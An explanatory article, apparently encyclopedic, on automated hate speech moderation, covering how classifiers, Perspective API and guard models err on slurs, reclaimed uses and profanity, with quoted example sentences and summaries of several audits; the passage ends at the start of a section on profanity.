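# Slurs, profanity and implicit derogation in automated hate speech moderation

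## What moderation models decide and how they err

Automated hate speech moderation uses software to judge whether a text attacks people for who they are. Social networks, news sites and forums rely on it because they receive more posts than human moderators can read. When the software flags a post, the site may hide it, delete it or send it to a person for review. AI developers use the same kind of software to filter language models' training text and to check what those models write.

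Whether a post is hateful depends on its meaning, but the easiest evidence for a model to pick up is single words. A slur is a word that conventionally derogates people for belonging to a group. Profanity is obscene or taboo language that targets no group by its meaning. Many hateful posts contain neither and leave the reader to infer the hostility, which is known as implicit derogation. People also swear in good humour, quote slurs to condemn them, and reclaim slurs aimed at their own group, so many harmless posts contain slurs or profanity. A model that relies too heavily on these words will therefore miss some hateful posts and flag some harmless ones.

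### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Hate speech attacks or demeans people for a protected characteristic. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) lists these characteristics as age, disability, gender identity, family status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation, broadly following British, American and European equality law. Under its definition, "You make me sick" is abuse but not hate speech, while "You immigrants make me sick" is hate speech because it attacks people for belonging to a group. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions from research, platform rules, official documents and chatbots into 14 elements. It also treats the attacked characteristic as the element that separates hate speech from merely offensive language.

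Offensive language here means wording that many readers find objectionable, especially obscenities and slurs. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, popularized the term "toxicity", which refers to "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion.

Hate speech depends on the target and the reason for the attack, offensive language depends on the choice of words, and toxicity depends on the effect on a conversation, so each can occur without the others. "I wish Muslims well, but no school should employ them" is hateful but politely worded, and it may drive nobody away from a forum where everyone agrees. "Nobody asked you, and you never know what you are talking about" is toxic but contains no obscene word and mentions no protected group. A music fan who writes that a rapper "just dropped the coldest video of all fucking time" uses a word that some readers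 dislike but attacks no one. Annotators for *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), the source of this last example, marked it as not offensive at all. They judged the whole post, whereas a stricter annotator might have judged the word.

Researchers define hate speech, offensive language and toxicity differently. Melis and colleagues treat all hate speech as offensive language because they define offensiveness by hostile intent. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes toxicity as a broader category that includes hate speech. A toxicity score is a poor substitute for a hate speech classification, and a model that looks wrong against one dataset's labels may be following another dataset's definition.

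The table sorts text into four cells by whether it is hateful and whether it contains profanity or slurs. Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) use the same division in *Profanity as a cue*, but only for profanity. Three of the examples come from their paper, and the one about immigrants fills in a HateCheck template.

| | No profanity or slur | Profanity or a slur |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | "There is no place for homosexuals in Namibia." | "These immigrants should shut the fuck up once and for all." |
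| Not hateful | "Refugees from Ukraine talk about life under occupation." | "Black Namibians are some of the best fucking people out there!" |

A system that only looked for bad words would classify the sentences about immigrants and Ukrainian refugees correctly, but it would miss the attack on gay people and wrongly flag the praise of black Namibians.

### From text to verdict

The simplest moderation system is a word list. Software flags any text that contains a listed word, without scoring the text or considering context. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) showed how badly this can work in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They took about 25,000 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of hateful expressions compiled by internet users, and had at least three people code each one. A majority of coders called only 5% of the tweets hate speech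 and 76% offensive but not hateful. Some of the rest had matched only because the list contained words like "bird" and "charlie".

A trained classifier replaces the list with weights learned from labelled examples. Davidson and colleagues built one from their coded tweets. Its inputs were words, short word sequences, and features such as parts of speech and sentiment. It computed a probability for each of the three labels and assigned the most probable one. It found 61% of the hate speech, and it was right about 44% of the tweets it labelled as hate speech.

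Later classifiers usually start from a pre-trained language model such as BERT, which has learned from large amounts of unlabelled text to represent each word in context. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled posts so that it can assign a probability to each label for a whole post. The developer either takes the most probable label or sets a probability threshold for applying a label. In principle, such a model can tell "I hate immigrants" from "I hate it when people insult immigrants", but whether it does depends on what it learned from the training posts.

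A commercial scoring service runs a model on the provider's computers, and customers send it texts and receive scores without seeing the model. The best-known service, Jigsaw's Perspective API, returns scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. The customer chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more hateful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

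*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's toxicity scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a mix that no real forum resembles. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment is severe or that 80% of readers would object to it. Researchers have often used 0.7 as the cutoff for toxicity, frequently without reporting it.

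Guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned to judge text against a list of harms. Their outputs differ, as Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, set out in an audit of several systems:

- Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a flag, safe or unsafe, and the hazard category involved. Its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics".
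- Google's ShieldGemma receives the text together with a written policy and produces a probability that the text violates it. The probability comes from the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. If these are *z*(Yes) and *z*(No), the probability of a violation is *e*^*z*(Yes) / (*e*^*z*(Yes) + *e*^*z*(No)). At the threshold of 0.5 that Chance and Chang used, a text counts as a violation when "Yes" is at least as likely as "No".
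- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives three yes-or-no answers: whether a user's request is harmful, whether a model's response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It names no category, so an outsider cannot tell whether hate or some other harm triggered the flag.

A general language model such as GPT-4o needs no training specific to moderation. The operator writes the policy into the prompt, adds the text, and asks for a label. Ye and colleagues, for example, told their models to act as a content-safety moderator, return exactly one label, and choose the best one even when uncertain. The model normally returns a label without a score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust and has to reword the policy instead. The effects of rewording are hard to predict. When Melis and colleagues gave three open models definitions of varying detail, fuller definitions sometimes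 reduced missed hate and sometimes reduced false alarms, but no pattern held for all three models.

### The end of Perspective API

Much of the evidence on moderation errors concerns Perspective, which is still running as of early December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw stopped taking usage requests after February and offers no help with migration. It says it is closing Perspective because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

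The loss is considerable because Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. They have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that later systems can still be compared with it. Older findings still need careful interpretation because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of text fragments, and the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%.

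Language models are taking over moderation. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread about a plugin for the forum software Discourse, a user asked whether to switch to general language models and was told yes. OpenAI's free moderation service, which scores texts in thirteen categories, is another common replacement. Researchers who use it still face part of the old problem, because OpenAI can change the model while keeping the service's name. They can keep open guard models at a fixed version, but whoever writes the policy prompt now decides what counts as hate. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

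### Measuring the errors

A moderation system can flag a harmless text (a false positive) or miss a hateful one (a false negative). Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues call the systematic forms of these errors over-moderation and under-moderation. An invented example shows why one overall figure cannot describe both. A forum receives 10,000 comments, of which 8,500 are harmless and clean, 1,300 are harmless but contain profanity, 60 are hateful and contain profanity or a slur, and 140 are hateful but contain neither. A filter flags every comment that contains a word on its list, which covers all the profanity and slurs used.

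| Measure | Definition | Result for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all comments judged correctly | 8,560 of 10,000 (85.6%) |
| Recall | Share of hateful comments flagged | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| False negative rate | Share of hateful comments missed | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless comments flagged | 1,300 of 9,800 (13.3%) |
| Precision | Share of flagged comments that are hateful | 60 of 1,360 (4.4%) |

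The filter is right about most comments because most are harmless and clean. A filter that flagged nothing would be more accurate, at 98%. A moderator reviewing the 1,360 flagged comments would find that about one in 23 was hateful, and would never see most of the hateful comments.

Precision also depends on how common hate is. On a test set where half the texts are hateful, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of 69%. Many research datasets contain far more hate than ordinary traffic does. Sap and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic. A filter may therefore be less precise on a real forum than in the paper that reports it.

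The overall false positive rate of 13.3% also hides where the errors fall, since the rate is 100% for harmless comments with profanity and 0% for those without it. Tests reveal this difference only if they report the four cells separately, and such tests have found that some real systems have a bias similar to the imaginary filter's.

For systems that return scores, the error rates also change with the threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore recommend measures based on the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text scores lower than a randomly chosen toxic one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates harmless from toxic texts perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUC measures only how well a model ranks texts, a model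 with a high AUC can still make many errors if the platform picks a bad threshold.

### The recurring test sets

Six collections of text supply much of the evidence on these errors, and they cover the four cells very unevenly.

HateCheck is the most controlled test set. Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,728 short English test cases in 29 groups, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. They worded the harmless cases to closely resemble hateful ones; for example, "I love immigrants" contrasts with "I hate immigrants". They dropped cases on which annotators disagreed, so the labels are unusually clear, but the sentences are simpler than much of what people post.

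Two datasets focus on hostility expressed without hostile words. The Implicit Hate Corpus, introduced in *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), has 22,584 posts, mainly from the Twitter accounts of American hate groups. It labels 6,346 as implicit hate and sorts these into types such as irony, stereotypes and threats. Only 3.2% of its hateful posts contain expletives, compared with 69.8% in the dataset by Davidson and colleagues. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign. Of these statements, 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs. Most of the labels record what the prompt was meant to elicit, and people checked only a sample.

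The Social Bias Inference Corpus, by Sap and colleagues, contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Annotators recorded whether each post was offensive, which group it targeted and what it implied. For example, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified.

The HateXplain dataset, by contrast, leans towards explicit language. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) used lists of hateful terms to collect its 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with many far-right users. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that led them to choose a hateful or offensive label. Some of the labels are doubtful. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts for which a model's prediction differed from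 the dataset's label, and judged 335 of them problematic.

Civil Comments is the closest of the six to everyday discussion. It holds nearly two million comments, about 450,000 of them labeled for the identities they mention. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the comments come from independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Each comment's toxicity label is the share of its annotators, usually up to ten, who called it toxic. A researcher who wants a yes-or-no answer must therefore choose a cut-off for the human labels as well as for the model's scores.

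## Slurs and their reclaimed, quoted and hostile uses

### Slurs, insults and identity terms

People use insults such as "jerk" and "creep" because of how someone behaves or looks, and calling one man a jerk implies nothing about other men. Bach's *Mean and Nasty Talk* contrasts these words with group slurs, which people apply to every member of a category. A speaker may aim a slur at one person, but belonging to the group is enough to make that person a target. Identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" also cover whole groups, but they do not derogate anyone. When someone uses an identity term in an attack, as in HateCheck's "You immigrants make me sick", the other words express the hostility.

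"Insult" and "slur" can refer to acts as well as words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* points out that people can insult or slur someone without using language. A lawyer can also read a slur aloud from a witness statement without slurring anyone. Hate speech policies mostly prohibit the act, but software can find the word far more easily. The encyclopedia also distinguishes derogation from offence. A slur used at a Ku Klux Klan rally derogates black people even if nobody present is offended.

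Which words count as slurs is partly a social question. Nunberg (2016), in *The Social Life of Slurs*, traces the modern sense of the noun to the 1960s. In a database of newspapers and magazines, he found "racial slur" only 17 times before 1960, usually describing a remark rather than a word, and 2,015 times in the 1980s. English speakers now call a word a slur only if it disparages people for things like race, religion or sexual orientation and they think the disparagement is unfair. Sailors call motorboat owners "stinkpotters", but hardly anyone would call that a slur. The French word "facho", for a fascist, doesn't count either, because most people think it is fair to disparage fascists.

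Nunberg observes that some groups that face a lot of hostility, including Muslims and women, have no common slur in Standard English that disparages the whole group. A list of slurs would therefore do little to protect them.

### Four accounts of a slur's force

Replacing a slur with the identity term for the same group removes the slur's insult but leaves the sentence about the same people. Philosophers disagree about where the insult comes from, and their answers affect how much a moderation system can infer from the word.

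Hom (2008), in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets*, argues that derogation is part of what a slur means. On his view, racist institutions fix that meaning through their stereotypes and discriminatory practices, whatever the speaker has in mind. A slur means roughly "someone who ought to suffer this discrimination for having these bad traits, because of belonging to this group". Nobody fits that description, so calling a person by a slur is always false.

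Others think that a speaker who uses a slur does two things. In Jeshion's Identity Expressivism, the speaker refers to the group, as with an identity term, and also expresses contempt for its members, treating membership as what defines them. Camp (2013), in *Slurring Perspectives*, replaces contempt with a perspective, a way of thinking about the group that listeners find hard to dislodge even while they reject it. In *The Semantics of Slurs*, she describes the speaker as saying that someone belongs to the group and, separately, endorsing a derogating perspective on it. Hedger (2012), in *The Semantics of Racial Slurs*, argues instead that slurs only express contempt and describe nothing, so many sentences containing them are neither true nor false.

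Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed in 2013 that a slur means exactly what the corresponding identity term means, and that it offends because society prohibits the word. *Slurs, synonymy, and taboo* (2022) reports that this idea has won little support, and proposes a revised version in which the taboo is part of the word's conventional meaning. In *Inflammatory Language*, Lepore has since rejected explanations based on meaning and on taboo, and attributed the offense to negative associations that only some utterances of the word trigger.

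Nunberg thinks that groups have their own words for outsiders, and that a speaker who slurs someone picks one of those words over the ordinary term, which signals an affiliation with the people who talk that way. In his view, slurring is not a matter of meaning at all. Hess singles out his theory because it covers this signalling, which other accounts tend to ignore.

Some slurs are much worse than others, and they differ in character too. Stojnić and Lepore (2025) argue that this counts against any theory on which slurs differ in meaning only by the group they target. Jeshion (2025) replies that her theory survives the objection. Nunberg similarly complains that theorists say little about how slurs for the same group differ. A moderation system that handles one slur well may therefore fail on another.

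### Negation, quotation, reclamation and praise

**Negation.** "Baldwin is not an n\*" (Hom 2025) offends even though it denies that the word applies. So does the question "Is Baldwin an n\*?" This is awkward for Hom because "not" normally cancels the meaning of the word it governs. He can answer that the sentence offends without derogating, since someone who says it probably thinks the word fits other people. Negation is less of a problem for the other three accounts. For Jeshion and Camp, the contempt or perspective is separate from the statement that the speaker negates. A prohibition covers the word wherever it occurs, and a speaker who negates a slur has still chosen it over the neutral term.

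However, a slur does not always express the speaker's own contempt. Nunberg cites the gay playwright Harvey Fierstein, who was describing other people's contempt when he said on television that "everybody loves to hate a homo".

Quoting a word normally distances the speaker from it, but Beaver and Stanley call slurs "hyper-projective" because some of their effects persist even in quotation. A theory based only on meaning struggles to explain this, because someone who mentions a word does not assert or express what it means. Jeshion answers that slurs offend through more than one mechanism, so a theory of their meaning need not explain all the offence they cause. Anderson and Lepore offer the simplest explanation, which is that the taboo on slurs also covers quoting them. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony (2025) argues that listeners react to the sound of a slur because they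 recognise it as a particular word.

Quoting a slur does not in itself make a person hateful. A woman who posts the abuse she received, including the slur, may upset readers, but she has not attacked anyone. On Nunberg's account, she has reported someone else's choice of word and need not share that person's affiliations.

**Reclaimed use.** Hom's theory must give a homophobic slur a second meaning when gay friends greet each other with it, because the institutions that fixed the first meaning still exist. Jeshion says that reclaimed slurs acquire new meanings, and distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, a group turns the word into an acceptable name for itself, as happened with "queer". In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves to show camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable from outsiders. Anderson and Lepore can exempt members of the group from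 the prohibition. Nunberg's theory also fits reclaimed use, since a word that signals membership of one community when bigots use it can signal membership of another when friends do. Antony notes that reclaimed words still offend when people use them as slurs.

**Praise.** "All [slur] are great people" combines a compliment with a slur. Hom's theory has the odd consequence that this sentence praises no one. If the slur is true of nobody, then in standard logic the sentence is true in the same empty way as "All unicorns are great dancers". For Jeshion and Camp, the speaker praises and disparages the group at the same time. For Anderson and Lepore, the word is still prohibited despite the compliment, and for Nunberg, an outsider who says this still sounds like the people who normally use the word.

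Someone who uses a slur may sincerely feel no contempt for the people it targets. In *Contested Slurs*, Bolinger imagines a neighbour who feels no contempt for people of Asian descent and sees nothing wrong with the slurs for them. One could object that she is mistaken about what the words mean, or that she has strong reasons to avoid them whatever they mean, but neither objection would establish that she hates anyone.

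The accounts differ in what they would let a moderator conclude from the word alone.

| Account | What the word shows | What a moderator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory meaning (Hom) | The word has a derogatory sense | Whether the writer uses the word in that sense or only mentions it |
| Contempt or perspective (Jeshion, Camp) | People conventionally use the word to disparage the group | Whether this writer does so, or is quoting or using a reclaimed sense |
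| Prohibition (Anderson and Lepore) | The writer has used a taboo word | Whether the writer is exempt, and whether the rule bans words or attacks |
| Affiliation (Nunberg) | Certain people typically talk this way | Who the writer is and whom they are addressing |

A platform could enforce a ban on particular words from the text alone, but on all four accounts, enforcing a rule against attacking people for who they are requires more than the text. Real policies mix the two kinds of rule. Chance and Chang note that ShieldGemma's hate speech policy names racial slurs as a violation but permits positive references to protected groups. A black writer's affectionate use of a racial slur falls under both clauses.

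### Seven systems and a compliment

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested the compliment on seven moderation systems: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They told the language models to rate each text for hate speech from 1 to 10 and judge whether it needed flagging, then rescaled all the scores to between 0 and 1.

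The researchers built each hostile sentence from "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, and a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most also included a call to act against the group, ranging from protest to extermination. The group names included identity terms, slurs, and political labels such as "commies". Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hostile sentences, so a difference in scores could come only from the group's name. Another 378,750 sentences were positive or neutral.

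The seven systems scored hostile sentences more alike when the sentences contained the worst slurs. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the systems' average scores exceeded 0.2, but for the most severe anti-black slur it was only 0.09. The Mistral service and Claude gave hostile sentences with that slur the maximum score, while Perspective averaged 0.81. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that the score Claude and GPT-4o needed before flagging a sentence was effectively zero for that slur, so the two models flagged nearly everything that contained it.

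The systems no longer agreed when the sentences were positive. Praise containing the most severe anti-black slur received an average score of 0.616 across the systems. For praise containing racial slurs, especially anti-black ones, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Mistral service treat slurs as harmful regardless of the rest of the sentence, whereas systems such as OpenAI's give more weight to the positive sentiment.

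Words other than slurs could outweigh a compliment. Mistral's service also scored praise for white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03 or less. A derogatory label did not always raise the score, however. Scores for praise of "commies" averaged less than 0.035 across all seven systems.

The experiment shows which systems base their scores on the slur, but not which scores are right. Fasching and Lelkes class these compliments as implicit hate speech, even though the slur is explicit. That is a fair reading if the writer is an outsider. Claude's high scores would then be correct, and OpenAI's low ones would reflect a failure to detect the slur. If the writer belongs to the group, the same sentence may express pride. The templates give no information about the writer, and the researchers had no human judgments to compare with the scores. They have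 since begun collecting some, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing pejorative words, which makes its results less reliable. All four language models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about their current successors.

### What community members wanted reported

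A better way to judge a verdict on a reclaimed slur is to ask people from the group the slur targets. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) did this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* for the n-word, the "f-word" (the homophobic slur, not the obscenity) and the b-word for women. The b-word is less clearly a slur than the other two, because people often use it to insult a particular woman for her behaviour, and also as a verb for complaining.

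The researchers collected about 12,000 posts from Twitter and added examples from existing datasets. They used a toxicity classifier to pick out posts with very high or very low scores and selected 100 for each word. They then recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for researchers. Six people annotated the n-word posts, six the f-word posts and nine the b-word posts.

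Annotators saw only the text of each post. They said whether the slur was used in a derogatory way, whom it was aimed at, and whether the writer was, for example, quoting, discussing the word or answering someone else's abuse. Assuming the writer belonged to the group, they also chose between pride reclamation, insular reclamation and neither. They then said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, once assuming the writer belonged to the group and once assuming the writer did not.

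The table gives the percentage of annotators' answers that were "yes", leaving out blanks.

| Word | The use is derogatory | Report if the writer is in the group | Report if the writer is outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 57% | 29% | 56% |
| b-word | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| n-word | 46% | 24% | 54% |
| All three | 58% | 32% | 56% |

Every post contained a slur, but annotators opposed reporting in most of their answers when the writer belonged to the targeted group, and in 44% even when the writer was an outsider. When the writer belonged to their own group, they also judged more uses derogatory than they wanted reported. Many annotators evidently did not want software to intervene when people disparaged others in their own community.

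The annotators disagreed more than the averages suggest. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees, 0 when they agree only as often as expected at random, and negative when they agree less than that. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high. The highest alpha for any question was 0.33, on whether a use of the b-word was derogatory. On the kind of reclamation, alpha ranged from 0.05 for the n-word to 0.18 for the b-word. On whether to report an outsider's use of the n-word, it was −0.06.

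Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One annotator took a post saying that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé's album, and another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements came from personal history. In interviews with seven of the annotators, a transgender participant said they did not reclaim the f-word because they regarded it as belonging to gay men. Another participant heard malice in the n-word when it ended in "-er" and reclamation when it ended in "-a".

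Annotators who thought a post was quoting the n-word were much more likely to let their decision on reporting it depend on whether the writer was black. With only six annotators, this is a rough indication, but it fits philosophers' observation that quoting a slur does not remove all of its offensiveness.

Chance and colleagues then compared the share of annotators who would report each post with Perspective's score for identity attack. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators imagined a black writer and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. No post containing the n-word scored below 0.40. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as if every writer were an outsider. The comparison is approximate, since Perspective's scores are not shares of readers.

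Perspective scored some posts containing the word "f\*g" too high and others too low. It gave a high score to "Smoking 20 f\*gs at once is insanity", in which the word is British slang for cigarettes. But for a post asking why people were "being f\*gs" about the politician Ron Paul, its score was 0.79 lower than the share of annotators who would have reported an outsider for writing it.

These results come from 21 people, mostly connected with AI research, and from posts that a classifier had already placed at the extremes, so they cannot establish what black, gay or female users in general want. They do show that members of a targeted group can disagree about the correct answer.

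### An audit of newer systems

Several studies have found that models handle reclaimed slurs badly. Cohen (2024) describes one in *Flagged for Being Queer*, in which Rebecca Dorn and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested five language models on non-derogatory uses of LGBTQ slurs. Gender-queer annotators had labelled the examples. In some cases the models were right less than 24% of the time.

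Chance and Chang ran their audit of newer systems on the 300 IYKYK posts. They paired four moderation systems with general models from the same families:

- OpenAI's Omni-Moderation with GPT-4o
- Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1
- ShieldGemma with Gemma 2
- WildGuard with WildChat, a version of Llama fine-tuned on conversations with chatbots

The comparison included Perspective as a ninth system. The general models were expected to do better, on the theory that training for moderation makes a model less sensitive to context, but the results showed no such pattern.

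#### Turning flags into labels

The general models could directly label a slur as "reclaimed" or "derogatory". Chance and Chang report such labels from Omni-Moderation too, although the service normally returns only scores. The researchers converted the other systems' outputs into these two labels. They counted a post as "derogatory" for Llama Guard 3 if the output was "unsafe", for WildGuard if the output classified the text as a harmful request, for ShieldGemma if the probability of a policy violation was at least 0.5, and for Perspective if the identity attack score was at least 0.7. They counted every unflagged post as "reclaimed".

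This translation is a reasonable test of whether a platform using these systems would suppress reclaimed speech, but a poor test of whether the systems recognise reclamation, because they were not asked to identify it. ShieldGemma may flag a friendly use of a racial slur because its policy names racial slurs, in which case the policy is at fault. A system that passes a post may have treated it as a harmless quotation rather than as reclaimed speech.

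The test is least fair to WildGuard, because its developers built it mainly to check what people ask chatbots and what chatbots reply, and a post greeting a friend is neither. Chance and Chang acknowledge this and say that their results do not show that the systems fail at their intended jobs. They defend the test by saying that platforms increasingly reuse such systems for other purposes. The result is therefore a good warning to a forum considering WildGuard, but weak evidence about how well WildGuard works as a chatbot filter.

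Chance and Chang also converted the human labels, taking the majority answer to the question about reclamation and relabelling "neither" as "derogatory". But "neither" can describe a quotation, a discussion of the word or a remark about cigarettes. Using IYKYK's separate question about derogatory use would have avoided this problem. Annotators also answered the reclamation question assuming that the writer belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not tell the models to assume this, so some of the models' apparent errors may be answers to a different question.

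#### Agreement with the community labels

Chance and Chang measured agreement between each system and the majority label with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If *a* is the share of posts on which the two agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

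Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts are labeled reclaimed, so a system that called half the posts reclaimed would match the labels 50% of the time by chance (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.41). For that system, a kappa of 0.30 would mean agreement on 65% of the posts, and −0.10 would mean agreement on 45%.

Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative and the best, from Llama 3, was 0.04. Chance and Chang suggest that the systems serve black users worst, and they note that the b-word's reclaimed use is the most familiar in mainstream culture. Another possible explanation is that annotators disagreed most about the n-word. When Chance and colleagues merged pride and insular reclamation into one category, their annotators' alpha fell in the same order, from 0.21 for the b-word to 0.10 for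 the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. If annotators agree no more than they would by chance, the majority label depends partly on who took part, and no system can match it reliably. However, Perspective's high scores for the n-word do not depend on these labels, and they are evidence of a real disadvantage for black users.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, for all three slurs, and nearly every derogatory one. Its accuracy was 37%, the lowest of any system. It seems to be the clearest case of a system reacting to a word, but the audit cannot prove this because all 300 posts contained slurs. WildGuard might also have flagged many blunt or sexual posts without slurs.

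Llama Guard 3 flagged posts containing the f-word and the n-word most often, including reclaimed uses. It almost always classified flagged posts as hate, and every other category appeared fewer than ten times per slur. The categories were largely the same for reclaimed and derogatory posts. Llama Guard's definition of hate covers text that demeans or dehumanises people, and friends who greet each other with a reclaimed slur do neither. The model therefore seems to depart from its own policy when it flags such uses as hate, whereas ShieldGemma could be following its policy exactly.

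Omni-Moderation made errors in both directions. It gave many reclaimed posts raised scores for hate or harassment, and it scored many derogatory uses of the b-word close to zero for hate.

### Does explaining reclamation help?

Chance and Chang also tested whether a longer prompt would help. Their basic prompt told the model to decide whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, name the context and give a reason. The longer prompt also defined both labels, explained eight possible contexts, and told the model to assume the writer belonged to the group. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the definitions from those of the information about the writer, because the longer prompt added both at once.

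GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 moved closer to the human labels. Llama 3 and WildChat moved further away, and more of their changed answers were wrong than right. With the longer prompt, only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation exceeded 59% accuracy, the score for labelling every post as reclaimed.

The prompt changed the models' explanations more consistently than their decisions. Under the basic prompt, the explanations cited details of the post, such as laughing emojis or a playful tone. Under the longer one, they repeated the definitions, and "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" appeared in explanations for all three slurs. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, even became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. The longer prompt apparently affected how the answers were worded, but this doesn't show that the models interpreted the posts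 any better.

The models also remained poor at telling quotation, counter-speech and the other contexts apart. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 40% and Gemma 2's from 25% to 41%, while WildChat's fell from 28% to 5% because it put almost everything into three categories. Human annotators barely agreed on the contexts, with alphas from −0.03 to 0.22, so these accuracy figures are also based on unreliable labels.

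The effect of such a change is clearest in ShieldGemma, because it returns a probability. Chance and Chang added a sentence to its hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. This lowered the probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Verdicts change mostly for posts near the threshold, since a post whose score drops by 0.13 goes from flagged to unflagged only if it started between 0.5 and 0.63.

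The results for individual slurs make it doubtful that the new sentence made ShieldGemma even slightly better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. The two averages did move 0.07 further apart, whereas they would have fallen equally if the sentence had only made the model more lenient. But for the n-word the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones, and for the b-word the reduction was smaller for reclaimed posts (0.02) than for derogatory ones (0.05). The overall difference must therefore come from the f-word posts, from the different mix of labels for each slur, or from both.

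Chance and Chang report that ShieldGemma's F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and a lenient system can score well on it when most posts are reclaimed. A system that passed all 300 posts regardless of content would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.74, higher than the improved ShieldGemma's score.

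The evidence therefore mostly supports Chance and Chang's interpretation that the new sentence acted like a higher threshold. Researchers could test this directly by keeping the original policy, raising the threshold until ShieldGemma flagged as many posts as it did under the new policy, and comparing the errors. If the errors were about the same, the platform could have raised the threshold instead of rewriting the policy. Either change would let through more derogatory posts along with the reclaimed ones.

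Chance and Chang recommend that human reviewers judge posts whose meaning depends on the speaker, and that the affected communities have a say in the policy. Reviewers could look at a conversation or a profile, which the annotators never saw, but they would probably still disagree about many posts. Chance and colleagues oppose having software guess whether a writer is black, gay or female, because platforms would have to build surveillance tools to do it.

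## Profanity and why it is mistaken for hatred

An obscenity such as "shit" or "fucking" usually just adds force or feeling without changing what a sentence is about, whereas any sentence containing a slur refers to a group. One of the harmless test cases by Röttger and colleagues is "I wish someone could get me the fuck out of here". Deleting "the fuck" makes the speaker sound less desperate, but the sentence is still about wanting to leave.

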